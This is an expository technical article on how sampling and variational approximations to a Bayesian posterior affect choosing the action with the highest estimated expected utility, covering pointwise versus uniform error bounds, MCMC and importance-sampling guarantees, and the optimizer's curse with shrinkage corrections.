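# Pointwise and uniform accuracy guarantees for approximate posterior expectations

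## Choosing an action by estimated expected utility

Bayesian decision theory describes how to choose an action when its result depends on an unknown quantity θ. The decision-maker starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The updated distribution is the posterior. Each available action a has a utility u(a, θ), which measures how good its outcome would be if θ were the true value. The true expected utility of a, written U(a), is the average of u(a, θ) over all values of θ, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Under the theory, the decision-maker should choose the action with the highest U(a). Some proposals for AI agents that are uncertain about their own goals have the same form.

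In most realistic problems, the decision-maker cannot compute U(a) exactly, so they estimate it for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. The quality of that choice depends on the errors in the estimates. The usual error bounds are poorly suited to this procedure because they hold for one expectation fixed in advance, while which estimate is highest depends on all the estimates and their errors.

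*Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) introduces the theory with a computer repair problem. The computer is in good condition with posterior probability 0.4 and in poor condition with probability 0.6. A working computer is worth €30 to its owner. A repair costs €10 and always succeeds, so repairing yields €20 in either case, while doing nothing yields €30 if the computer is in good condition and €0 if it is in poor condition. The expected utilities are therefore 20 for repairing and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = 12 for doing nothing, so an owner who does nothing gives up €8 in expectation. This loss is the regret of the choice, defined as the true expected utility of the best action minus that of the chosen action. Regret does not depend on the computer's actual condition. Even if the computer turns out to be fine and the repair was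 unnecessary, repairing was still the better choice on the evidence.

Expected utility is easy to compute with two possible states, but it can be hard to compute in general. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022), in *Computing Bayes*, point out that this difficulty arose in the problem Thomas Bayes posed in an essay read to the Royal Society in 1763, where the posterior had a simple formula but the probability he wanted from it generally did not. Modern problems add two obstacles. The posterior density is usually known only up to a constant factor, because the constant is itself an intractable integral, and θ may consist of many unknown numbers. A grid with ten points along each of 20 dimensions has 10²⁰ points. By contrast, the error of an average over n independent random draws from the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the dimension.

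A request for the posterior expectation of one function, here usually the utility of one action, is a query. The answer that an approximate method gives for action a is the estimated expected utility, Û(a). With draws θ₁, …, θₙ from the posterior, the simplest estimate is

Û(a) = [u(a, θ₁) + … + u(a, θₙ)] / n.

The same draws can be used for every query. Gimenez and colleagues reuse draws this way to study how many wolves the French authorities might remove in a year. They fit a population model to annual abundance estimates, run two sampling chains of 20,000 steps, and discard the first 2,000. For each remaining draw, they simulate possible populations for the following year under each candidate number of removals. The utility combines a net benefit per wolf removed with a penalty for the risk that the population falls below a threshold. They recommend the number of removals with the highest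 average utility.

An unlucky set of draws can reverse a decision. If the computer's owner takes ten independent draws of its condition, seven or more come out "good" about 5.5 percent of the time. The estimate for doing nothing is then at least 21, while the estimate for repairing is still 20, so the owner does nothing, with a regret of €8. With 100 draws, the chance of this reversal is below one in a million.

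### Three ways of producing the estimate

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces draws by a random walk through the possible values of θ. Each step proposes a small random change to the current value and compares the posterior densities at the two values. If the new value has the higher density, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one, or else stays where it is. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio, which makes the method widely usable. Under suitable conditions, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of u(a, θ) along the walk estimates U(a). Nearby draws are similar, so n of them typically give a less accurate estimate than n independent draws would. A finite run may also miss regions that matter.

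Importance sampling takes independent draws from a proposal, a distribution that is easy to sample, and weights them to correct for its difference from the posterior. The weight of a draw is its posterior density divided by its proposal density, and Û(a) is the weighted average of the utilities. For the computer, the proposal could be a fair coin. A "good" draw then has weight 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and a "poor" draw has weight 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If ten tosses give five of each, the estimate for doing nothing is (5 × 0.8 × 30)/(5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1.2) = 12, which is the exact expected utility. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the proposal resembles the posterior.

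A variational approximation replaces sampling from the posterior with optimization. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, such as the Gaussians, and searches for the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence from q to the posterior, which is the average under q of log(q density / posterior density). Û(a) is then the expectation of u(a, θ) under q. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, illustrate the risk with a nuclear plant of uncertain temperature. The posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one around the meltdown point, and the Gaussian chosen by this criterion covers the large hump and misses the small one. In a version of this problem that Morais and Pillow (2022) worked through in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate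 Bayesian decision-making*, the best action was to leave the reactor on under the variational approximation but to shut it down under the exact posterior.

Martin and colleagues class the two sampling methods as "exact" and the variational one as "approximate", according to the quantity each method estimates. Sampling estimates U(a) itself, and more draws can in principle make its error as small as one likes, whereas a variational method estimates an expectation under a distribution other than the posterior. Any run of an "exact" method still stops at a finite n and leaves an error.

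### One action at a time, or all actions at once

Let A be the set of available actions, ε a tolerance for error, and δ a small probability of failure over the randomness of the draws. Two guarantees are then easy to confuse:

- Pointwise: for every action a in A, with probability at least 1 − δ, |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ ε.
- Uniform: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action a in A, |Û(a) − U(a)| ≤ ε.

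The two guarantees differ only in the order of "for every action" and "with high probability", but that order can greatly affect which action is chosen. Under a pointwise guarantee, the estimates for different actions can fail in different runs. Suppose a method estimates the expected utilities of 100 actions. It wildly overestimates the first action in one percent of runs, the second in a different one percent, and so on, and is otherwise exact. The estimate for any action named in advance is right in 99 percent of runs. But every run contains one wild overestimate, so choosing the action with the highest estimate always selects the overestimated one. If all 100 overestimates instead occurred in the same one percent of runs, the pointwise guarantee would be unchanged, but the uniform guarantee would also hold at 99 percent.

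Even as the number of draws goes to infinity, estimates that converge at each action separately can still lead to a poor choice. Doss and Park (2018), in *An MCMC Approach to Empirical Bayes Inference and Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis*, study a similar problem, using Markov chain draws to estimate a whole curve and find where it peaks. They note that convergence at each point does not ensure that the estimated peak converges to the true one. For example, let the actions be the numbers from 0 to 1, with U(a) = a, so that the best action is 1. Let the nth estimate equal U plus a narrow spike of height 2 around a = 1/n, with no spike at 0 itself. At any fixed action, the error is zero once n is large enough. But the highest estimate always lies on the spike, so the chosen action approaches 0 and the regret tends to 1, the worst possible value. Doss and Park give conditions under which the largest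 error over the whole curve goes to zero for Markov chain averages, and show that the estimated peak then also converges under a mild further assumption.

### From estimation error to regret

A uniform bound on the error gives a bound on regret in a few lines. Write b for the best action, the one that maximizes U, and c for the chosen action, the one that maximizes Û. Adding and subtracting the two estimates gives

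U(b) − U(c) = [U(b) − Û(b)] + [Û(b) − Û(c)] + [Û(c) − U(c)].

The left side is the regret. The middle bracket on the right is zero or negative, because c has the highest estimate. Neither of the other brackets can exceed the largest error over all actions. Therefore

regret ≤ 2 × the largest value of |Û(a) − U(a)| over a in A.

The argument comes from statistical learning theory, where a learner picks the prediction rule with the smallest average loss on a sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) set it out line by line in *Statistical Learning Theory*, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives a compact version that also covers the case where no rule is exactly best. Here, actions replace prediction rules, draws replace training examples, and negative utility replaces loss. The algebra does not depend on how Û was obtained, so it holds for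 both a variational approximation and an average over draws.

The factor of two cannot be removed in general. Suppose two actions have true expected utilities of 2ε and 0, and both estimates are ε. Each error is ε, but breaking the tie the wrong way loses 2ε of expected utility. If the best action beats every other by more than 2ε, a uniform error of at most ε guarantees the right choice. For the computer, the gap is 8, so any uniform error below 4 is small enough.

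Stopping one step earlier in the proof gives a sharper inequality:

regret ≤ [Û(c) − U(c)] + [U(b) − Û(b)].

Regret is at most the overestimate at the chosen action plus the underestimate at the best one. When seven of the ten draws are "good", the owner overestimates the value of doing nothing by 21 − 12 = 9 and estimates the value of repairing exactly. The bound is therefore 9. The actual regret is 8, because the estimate for doing nothing is 1 higher than the estimate for repairing.

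The two terms need different treatment. The best action is unknown, but it depends only on the posterior and is fixed before sampling, so a pointwise guarantee covers it. The chosen action depends on the draws. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, observe that in the learning setting this dependence biases the estimate at the selected option, and that an ordinary law of large numbers does not apply to it. They call it crude to replace the error at the selected option by the largest error over all options, but add that in some classification problems no better bound is available, apart from a constant factor, without stronger assumptions.

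The sharper inequality also shows that underestimating a poor action's expected utility does no harm, because it only makes the action less likely to be chosen, whereas overestimating it may lead to the wrong choice. In learning theory, a one-sided form of uniform convergence similarly determines whether picking the rule with the smallest sample loss succeeds, a result that *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) credits to Vapnik.

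Uniform accuracy is therefore sufficient for a good choice but not necessary. In the computer example, doing nothing is better than repairing only if the probability that the computer is in good condition exceeds 2/3. An approximation that put this probability at zero would greatly underestimate the expected utility of doing nothing, at 0 instead of 12, but would still lead the owner to repair. In *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, Plummer (2026) defines an approximate posterior as ε-adequate for a decision if at least one action that is optimal under it has regret of at most ε under the exact posterior. Very different distributions can be ε-adequate for the same decision. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues note that infinitely many approximations lead to the right action in the nuclear plant example.

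A single choice based on a finite number of draws can be right even when most of the estimates are poor. This is consistent with a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. As Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state it, uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for the rule with the smallest sample loss to approach the best rule in its class. The theorem applies to that one selection procedure as the sample grows without limit, and other procedures can choose well without accurate estimates for every action. Uniform accuracy also provides a reliable value for whichever action is chosen. An owner who has to weigh the repair against a dealer's offer for the machine needs that value as well as the ranking.

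### Computational error and modeling error

All of this takes the posterior as given, and the posterior may itself be wrong. Suppose the probability of 0.4 rests on a mistaken prior, and a correct analysis would have given 0.8. Doing nothing would then be worth €24 and the repair would be a waste of money, yet any number of draws from the mistaken posterior would only bring the estimate closer to 12. Writing V(a) for the expected utility under a correct prior and model, the total error splits into two parts:

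V(a) − Û(a) = [V(a) − U(a)] + [U(a) − Û(a)].

The first bracket is modeling error and the second is computational error. More draws can reduce only the computational error. Better evidence or a better model changes U(a) itself, so the computation has to start again.

Correcting misspecified beliefs does not remove computational error, or vice versa. Lacoste-Julien (2010) points out in *Approximate Inference for the Loss-Calibrated Bayesian* that people whose beliefs are well specified usually still need approximations to act on them. This section considers only computational error, so an estimate is wrong to the extent that it differs from U(a), the expected utility of action a under the decision-maker's actual posterior.

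## What sampling methods guarantee for one question at a time

Sampling theory gives good bounds on the computational error of a single query if the query does not depend on the draws. With n independent draws from the posterior, the typical error is the standard deviation of u(a, θ) divided by √n. Markov chain Monte Carlo and importance sampling each need a correction to this formula.

### Correlated draws

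For a long run of a Markov chain, the correction comes from a central limit theorem. Under conditions that Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, review, the error Û(a) − U(a) is approximately normal for large n, with mean zero and variance

τ(a) × Var[u(a, θ)] / n.

Here Var[u(a, θ)] is the variance of the utility under the posterior, and τ(a) is the integrated autocorrelation time, which equals 1 plus twice the sum, over all k ≥ 1, of the correlation between the utility at one step and the utility k steps later. It equals 1 for independent draws. If it equals 20, then 20,000 steps give about the same accuracy as 1,000 independent draws.

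Suppose a chain samples the condition of the computer, which is good with posterior probability 0.4. At each step the chain keeps its current value with probability 19/21 and otherwise takes a fresh draw from the posterior. This chain is easy to analyze, though anyone who could take fresh draws would not need it. The correlation after k steps is (19/21)ᵏ, so τ is 20. The utility of doing nothing is €30 if the computer is in good condition and €0 otherwise, with variance 30² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 216. After 20,000 steps the standard error is √(20 × 216/20,000), or about €0.46, and about 95 percent of runs give an estimate within €0.91 of the true expected utility, €12. An analyst who mistook the steps for independent draws would report a standard error of about €0.10.

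Both τ and the variance depend on the action. Repairing yields €20 in either condition, so its estimate has no error. Suppose θ also includes the price of a spare part, which the chain redraws independently at every step. An action whose utility depends only on this price has τ = 1, so for that action the same run counts as 20,000 independent draws. The effective number of draws therefore depends on the action, and a run that is long enough for some actions may be too short for others.

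In practice, analysts estimate the variance of the error from the run itself. According to *A Short Review of Ergodicity and Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021), this works for long runs if the function's absolute value, raised to some power above four, has a finite posterior expectation.

A finite variance under the posterior does not by itself ensure that the central limit theorem holds. In an example from Roberts and Rosenthal, the posterior is an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the chain proposes each new value independently from an exponential distribution with mean one half or less. The chain rarely proposes large values of θ, so when it reaches one, it stays there for a very long time. As a result, the estimate of the posterior mean of θ does not satisfy a central limit theorem with errors of order 1/√n, even though every moment of θ is finite.

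The general condition behind this failure involves r(θ), the probability that the chain stays at θ for one more step. If n times the posterior expectation of [u(a, θ) − U(a)]² r(θ)ⁿ grows without limit, the theorem fails for action a. Brown, Rosenthal and Zhou (2026), in *Markov Chain CLTs*, gave the first complete proof. They derived it from an exact criterion, which asks for a function g that solves the Poisson equation

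g(θ) − E[g(θ′) | θ] = u(a, θ) − U(a),

where θ′ is the state after θ. One can usually think of g(θ) as the total excess utility, summed over all future steps, that the chain can expect when it starts from θ. For a chain started from the posterior, the central limit theorem holds exactly when the equation has a finite solution for which the surprise at each step, g(θ′) − E[g(θ′) | θ], has a finite mean square. That mean square is then the variance in the theorem, before division by n. Because u(a, θ) appears in the equation, the criterion applies to one action at a time.

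Some chains pass this test for every function with finite variance. *Variance bounding Markov chains* (2008) shows that, for a reversible chain, all functions with finite variance satisfy a central limit theorem exactly when one constant bounds the limiting variance of every function whose posterior variance is 1. (A reversible chain, once it has reached the posterior, looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards. The basic Metropolis method is reversible.) The constant limits the typical error for each action separately, but the largest error among all actions in a single run can be much greater.

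### Bounds for a finite number of steps

A central limit theorem describes behavior as n goes to infinity. Bounds that hold at a given n need a measure of how quickly the chain's dependence on its past states fades. Let λ be the largest absolute correlation between any function of one state and any function of the next. The spectral gap is 1 − λ, which equals 2/21 for the computer chain.

For a reversible chain that starts from the posterior, a bound from Novak and Rudolf (2013), in *Computation of expectations by Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, gives

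E[(Û(a) − U(a))²] ≤ 2 Var[u(a, θ)] / [n(1 − λ)].

With 20,000 steps, the right side for doing nothing is 0.227. Its square root is €0.48, close to the €0.46 from the central limit theorem.

A bound on the mean square limits the probability of a large error only weakly. For utilities with a finite range R, the difference between the largest and smallest possible values, there is a stronger result. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved that a chain started from the posterior satisfies

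P(|Û(a) − U(a)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−[(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)] × 2nε²/R²).

With λ = 0, this is Hoeffding's 1963 inequality for independent draws. For the computer chain, the factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) is 1/20, so 20,000 steps again count as 1,000 independent draws. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a much shorter proof and explains why no larger factor would be valid for every chain. The limiting case is a chain that has two equally likely states and, like the computer chain, either stays where it is or redraws at each step.

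The three results give different margins for the same 20,000 steps:

| Result | What the analyst must know | 95 percent margin for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem (approximate) | τ and the variance for this utility | €0.91 |
| Hoeffding-type inequality | Spectral gap and range of the utility | €1.29 |
| Mean-square bound, with Chebyshev's inequality | Spectral gap and variance of the utility | €2.13 |

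All three are far below the €8 that separates the two actions.

The utility must have a finite range. Fan and colleagues show that no inequality of the same form, whatever its constant, holds for a normally distributed utility when each step of the chain either keeps the current value or draws a new one. Such a chain has a small but positive probability of keeping its first value for all n steps. The average then equals that single draw, however extreme, which makes the average's tail too heavy for the inequality.

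The spectral gap is also hard to establish in realistic problems. Novak and Rudolf analyze sampling from the uniform distribution on a convex body in d dimensions that contains a ball of radius 1 and lies inside a ball of radius r. At each step, the chain picks a random direction and jumps to a random point of the body along that line. The number of steps it needs to reach an error of ε is at most a constant times d²r²(1/ε² + d log r), which grows only polynomially with dimension. But the constants are so large that the theorem requires the analyst to discard more than 10¹⁶ initial steps, even in the easiest cases. Results like this indicate how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, but an analyst deciding when to stop a run usually relies on the central limit theorem and an estimated variance.

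### Start-up bias and random fluctuation

The bounds above assume that the chain starts from the posterior. A real chain starts from a different distribution, so its early states don't follow the posterior and the expected value of the estimate differs from U(a). This start-up bias is separate from the random fluctuation of the estimate around its expected value.

Total variation distance controls the bias for all bounded utilities at once. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that this distance, defined as the largest difference in the probability of any event, also equals the largest difference in the expectation of any function with values between 0 and 1. The difference is largest for the function that equals 1 where the first distribution has the higher density and 0 elsewhere, and the expectation of that function is the probability of an event. If the distribution of the state at step t has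 total variation distance D from the posterior, the expected utility at that step is within R × D of U(a) for every action a with utility range R. The bound also covers an action that the decision-maker picks after looking at the draws, because D does not depend on them.

Suppose the computer chain starts in "good". After t steps, the probability that it has not yet redrawn is (19/21)ᵗ, and its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.6 × (19/21)ᵗ. Novak and Rudolf derive a rule for the length of the burn-in, the initial stretch of the run that the analyst discards. Their rule sets it at 46 steps here, which reduces the distance to about 0.006. For any action with a range of €30, the expected utility at that step is off by at most €0.18, and the bias keeps shrinking as the run continues. The burn-in hardly matters for a run of 20,000 steps. If the analyst kept them all, the bias in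 the estimate for doing nothing would be about one cent, compared with a standard error of 46 cents.

Burn-in does not remove the fluctuation in the estimates, however long it is. A chain that starts exactly from the posterior has zero bias for every action, but its estimates still vary from run to run as the central limit theorem describes. The distance D concerns the distribution of one state over hypothetical repeated runs, but the decision-maker has only the draws from a single run.

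The two sources of error also affect different parts of the Hoeffding-type inequality. Kachaiev notes that if the ratio of the starting density to the posterior density never exceeds M, multiplying the bound by M is enough, and the exponent stays the same. For a start in "good", M is 1/0.4 = 2.5. M is the same for all utilities, but the inequality still holds for only one utility at a time.

### The bound for importance sampling

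Importance sampling has no start-up phase, and its draws are independent. Its accuracy depends on how much the weights of those draws vary. Let w(θ) be the weight at θ, and define

ρ = E[w(θ)²] / E[w(θ)]²,

with both expectations under the proposal. Dividing by the square in the denominator cancels any unknown constant in the posterior density. If the proposal equals the posterior, all weights are equal and ρ is 1. Otherwise, ρ is larger. For the fair-coin proposal, with its weights of 0.8 and 1.2, ρ = (0.64 + 1.44)/2 = 1.04. A proposal that gives "good" only one percent of the time has ρ ≈ 16.4, because each "good" draw has a weight of 40.

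Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, consider all functions with values between −1 and 1. Their Theorem 2.1, written here for actions with utilities in that range, states that

sup E[(Û(a) − U(a))²] ≤ 4ρ/n,

where "sup" is the supremum over all such actions, meaning the smallest number that none of their mean-square errors exceeds. The theorem also bounds the bias, which arises because the method divides by a random sum of weights, by 12ρ/n. Both bounds require ρ to be finite, and they scale up for utilities with a larger range. For doing nothing, 1,000 tosses of the fair coin give a bound of €0.97 on the root-mean-square error. The large-sample formula for this particular utility gives €0.46. The theorem is looser because it has to cover every utility in the range.

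According to the theorem, n much larger than ρ is enough for an accurate answer to any one query. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that n generally cannot be much smaller than ρ if the method is to work for every bounded function. For example, with ten draws from the one-percent proposal, about 90 percent of the time none is "good", and the estimate for doing nothing is €0 instead of €12. The paper's general argument uses a similar function, equal to 1 where the weights are moderate and 0 where they are very large. When n is too small, most runs have no draws from the region of large weights, so the estimate is 1 although the true expectation may be well below that. The required n can be very large, since ρ is at least the exponential of the KL divergence from the posterior to the proposal.

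### The order of supremum and expectation

In Theorem 2.1 the supremum stands outside the expectation. One first fixes an action, then averages its squared error over all possible sets of draws, and only then looks for the action with the largest average. The mean-square bound of Novak and Rudolf has the same order. A decision-maker who searches for the highest estimate does things the other way round, because the draws come first and the search can exploit whatever errors they contain. To cover every possible search, a bound would have to limit

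E[sup (Û(a) − U(a))²],

where the worst action may be different for each set of draws.

For a continuous posterior, this second quantity does not shrink as n grows. For any set of draws, there is an action that has utility 1 if θ equals one of the drawn values and −1 otherwise. Every draw gives a utility of 1, so the estimated expected utility is 1. But a continuous posterior gives probability zero to any finite set of points, so the true expected utility is −1. The squared error is 4, the largest possible value for utilities between −1 and 1. More draws do not help, because each new set has its own such action. The quantity with the supremum inside is therefore 4 for every n, while the quantity with the supremum outside is at most 4ρ/n.

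The two statements are consistent because they concern different actions. An action might have payoff 1 at a finite set of points chosen before sampling, and 0 everywhere else. With probability one, no draw lands on any of those points, so the estimate is 0, which is correct. But there are uncountably many such actions, and every run hits the points of some of them, so its estimates for those actions are wrong. Similarly, each of the 100 actions in the previous section is wildly overestimated only in its own one percent of runs, but every run overestimates one of them.

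A decision-maker who maximizes estimated value would choose a bad action every time. Suppose that all the actions of this kind are available, along with a safe one worth 0.9 whose estimate is exactly right. In every run, the decision-maker prefers a bet on the drawn points, which has an estimate of 1 but a true value of 0, so the regret is 0.9. The same happens with a Markov chain, whatever its spectral gap, if the bet pays at the states the chain has visited.

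Total variation distance also shows the difference. The weighted draws define a probability distribution on finitely many points. That set of points has probability 1 under this distribution and 0 under a continuous posterior, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, for every n. Agapiou and colleagues interpret their theorem as a bound on a different distance, defined for random distributions, with the supremum outside the expectation. They note that this distance reduces to total variation when the distributions are not random. For the random distribution defined by the draws, it can approach zero while the total variation distance stays at 1.

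### Estimating without covering the posterior

The same thing can happen with bets on large regions of θ, not just on exact values. Bob Carpenter, a developer of the statistical software Stan, considers a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions in *Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't "explore the posterior"* (2019), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Each coordinate can be positive or negative, which divides the space into 2²⁰ regions, or orthants, just over a million in all. In 30 dimensions there are more than a billion. As the dimension grows, no practical run can visit every orthant, so Carpenter argues that it is a mistake to think of sampling as exploring the whole posterior. Posterior means, predictions and the probabilities of events are all expectations, or averages, and a run can estimate them to a few decimal places after visiting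 a tiny fraction of the orthants.

This is right for queries fixed in advance. Take 20,000 independent draws from the 20-dimensional distribution, and suppose an action has utility 1 if the first coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.5, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0035, although fewer than two percent of the orthants contain a draw. Now suppose the action instead has utility 1 if θ lies in any orthant that contains a draw, and 0 otherwise. The same draws that give accurate estimates for Carpenter's queries give an estimate of 1 for this action, but its true expected utility is below 0.02 because all orthants are equally probable.

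Carpenter cautions that the estimate of a small tail probability will be zero to two or three decimal places. For an event with probability 0.0001, an estimate of zero has an error of only 0.0001, well within the usual bounds. But those bounds are on absolute error, and they scale with the range of the utility. If an action loses 10,000 when the event occurs and nothing otherwise, the same estimate misses an expected loss of 1.

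A guarantee for all actions at once is possible when no available utility can match the draws so closely. Let θ be a single number with a continuous posterior, and let each action be a bet that pays 1 if θ is below some threshold. There are infinitely many such bets, but none of them pays only at the drawn points. We can divide the posterior into 100 intervals of probability 0.01 each, using 99 thresholds. Suppose the estimates at these thresholds are all within 0.01 of the true probabilities. Any other threshold lies between two neighboring ones or beyond one end, and both the estimated and the true probability can only rise as the threshold rises, so the error at any threshold is at most 0.02.

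The infinite set of actions reduces to 99 fixed queries, and a pointwise bound applies to each. The chance that at least one of these bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. For an arbitrary set of actions, the corresponding count is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every action's utility to a given accuracy. Agapiou and colleagues point to an earlier theorem that uses covering numbers to bound the error over restricted classes of functions, but they note that these numbers are often intractable.

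## What picking the maximum does to errors that are small on average

When estimates of expected utility are noisy, the action with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even if each estimate is right on average. A decision-maker who computed expected utilities exactly would not have this problem, however many actions they searched.

### Selection under an exact posterior

Suppose the prior is correct, meaning that over many decisions θ varies as the prior describes, and suppose the decision-maker computes U(a) exactly for every action. The chosen action c then depends only on the evidence. Given that evidence, U(c) is the average of u(c, θ) over the remaining uncertainty about θ, so the utility received matches the expected utility on average, however many actions there are.

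Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulates a drug screen. Each run has ten drugs, whose true effects come from a standard normal distribution, and each measurement adds noise with variance 4, so the posterior mean of a drug's effect is one fifth of its measured effect. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The slope of true effects against measured effects was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the highest-measured drugs. The raw measurements of the highest-measured drugs were much too high, but their posterior means needed no further correction for the selection.

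Noise in the computation brings the overestimate back, because the error Û(a) − U(a) and the choice of option now both depend on the draws. A reader commenting on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, at first thought the effect contradicted the laws of conditional expectation, but then saw that estimating the payoffs by sampling makes the chosen option itself random.

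### The bias of the maximum

Assume that each estimate is unbiased, so that Û(a) averages to U(a) over repeated sets of draws. This holds for independent draws from the posterior, and for a Markov chain that starts from it. The maximum is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[max Û(a)] ≥ max E[Û(a)] = U(b),

where b is again the best action. One can also see this directly. In every run the highest estimate is at least Û(b), and Û(b) averages to U(b). The chosen action c, on the other hand, is never worth more than U(b). The overestimate at the chosen action is therefore zero or positive on average.

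Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same bias in randomized experiments and split it into two parts. In the notation used here,

Û(c) − U(c) = [Û(c) − U(b)] + [U(b) − U(c)].

The last bracket is the regret. If the estimates are unbiased, the bracket before it is zero or positive on average, by Jensen's inequality, so the expected regret is at most the expected overestimate at the chosen action.

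When the computer owner takes ten independent draws, both estimates are unbiased and one has no error at all. The higher estimate still averages €20.10, which is €0.10 more than the repair is worth. The owner wrongly does nothing in about 5.5 percent of runs and loses €8 each time, for an expected regret of €0.44. The expected overestimate at the chosen action is the sum of the €0.10 and the €0.44, or €0.54.

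### How the overestimate grows with the number of actions

Now take K actions with the same true expected utility, and let the errors e₁, …, e_K be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Every choice has zero regret, so the whole effect is overestimate. For any t > 0,

exp(t E[max eᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(t max eᵢ)] ≤ E[exp(t e₁)] + … + E[exp(t e_K)] = K exp(t²σ²/2).

Jensen's inequality gives the first step. The second holds because the largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum, and the last uses the standard formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max eᵢ] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals

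σ√(2 ln K).

The proof never uses independence, so the bound also covers correlated errors. If the errors are independent, the exact values are somewhat lower:

| Number of equally good actions | Expected overestimate, independent errors | Bound σ√(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 2.61σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ |

Going from a thousand actions to a million raises the expected overestimate by only half, but the overestimate is large compared with the error of one estimate. In the previous section, a run of 20,000 steps gave a standard error of €0.46 for doing nothing. If a decision-maker compared a million equally good actions, each with its own run of that accuracy, the highest estimate would be too high by about €2.3 on average.

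In most real choices, the actions differ in value. The bound still applies, because the overestimate at the chosen action cannot exceed the largest error, but the actual overestimate is usually smaller. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by estimated value. The blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* points out that the paper's "true value" can include the expected value an analyst would compute with unlimited time and computing power, and U(a) fits that description.

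One of Smith and Winkler's examples has three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. With no gap between neighboring values, the average overestimate is 0.85. With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. With a gap of 2, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. These numbers come from *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), which replaces figures from a faulty simulation. The original paper reported overestimates of 0.22 and 0.05 for gaps of 1 and 2, which made the overestimate seem to shrink much faster than it does as the gap grows.

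### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

So far every estimate has had the same amount of noise. If the noise varies, taking the highest estimate also favors the actions with the noisiest estimates, and this can lose a lot of utility. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box is the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. For one box the dice have one side, so its label, 50, is exact. For the other nine the dice have twenty sides, and the highest of their labels is 60. These nine boxes hold 45 coins each, so choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the box with the exact label.

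Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value. The analyst puts a prior on the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, and ranks the alternatives by their posterior means. Suppose the prior for every U(a) is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and Û(a) has normal error with standard deviation σ(a). The revised estimate is then

αÛ(a) + (1 − α)m, where α = s²/(s² + σ(a)²).

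For the noisy boxes, σ is about 8.2. With a prior mean of 45 coins and a standard deviation of 5, α is 0.27, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.1. The exact label stays at 50, so the ranking reverses. If every action has the same σ, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged and corrects only the value the analyst reports.

If the prior and the error distribution are correct, no overestimate remains on average, for the same reason that an exact posterior produces none. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for experiments at an online company. If selection acts jointly on the true effects and the measurements, the posterior is the same with or without a model of the selection.

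Shrinkage is difficult because it needs a second prior, over the expected utilities of the actions. The decision-maker's beliefs about θ imply one in principle, but working it out may be as hard as computing the utilities. In practice, an analyst estimates this prior's mean and spread from the estimated utilities. Berman and colleagues note that the estimated spread is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinkage may undervalue an option that is far better than the rest.

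Senn shows how much the estimate for the winner depends on the form of the prior. Suppose one of 100 drugs has a measured effect of 3, the other 99 average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance of each drug's effect. If the drugs' effects are independent under the prior, the posterior mean for the winner is 2, whatever the other measurements are. If a quarter of the prior variance comes from an effect common to the whole class of drugs, Senn's formula gives 2.19. If three quarters comes from the common effect, it gives 1.67. The prior for any single drug, taken alone, is the same in all three cases.

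The standard formula can also perform poorly when the true values have thick tails. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, it could do worse than no correction when a few effects were very large, because it shrank them too much. Their own method shrinks extreme estimates less. On 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, it reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 21 percent, compared with 12 percent for the standard formula.

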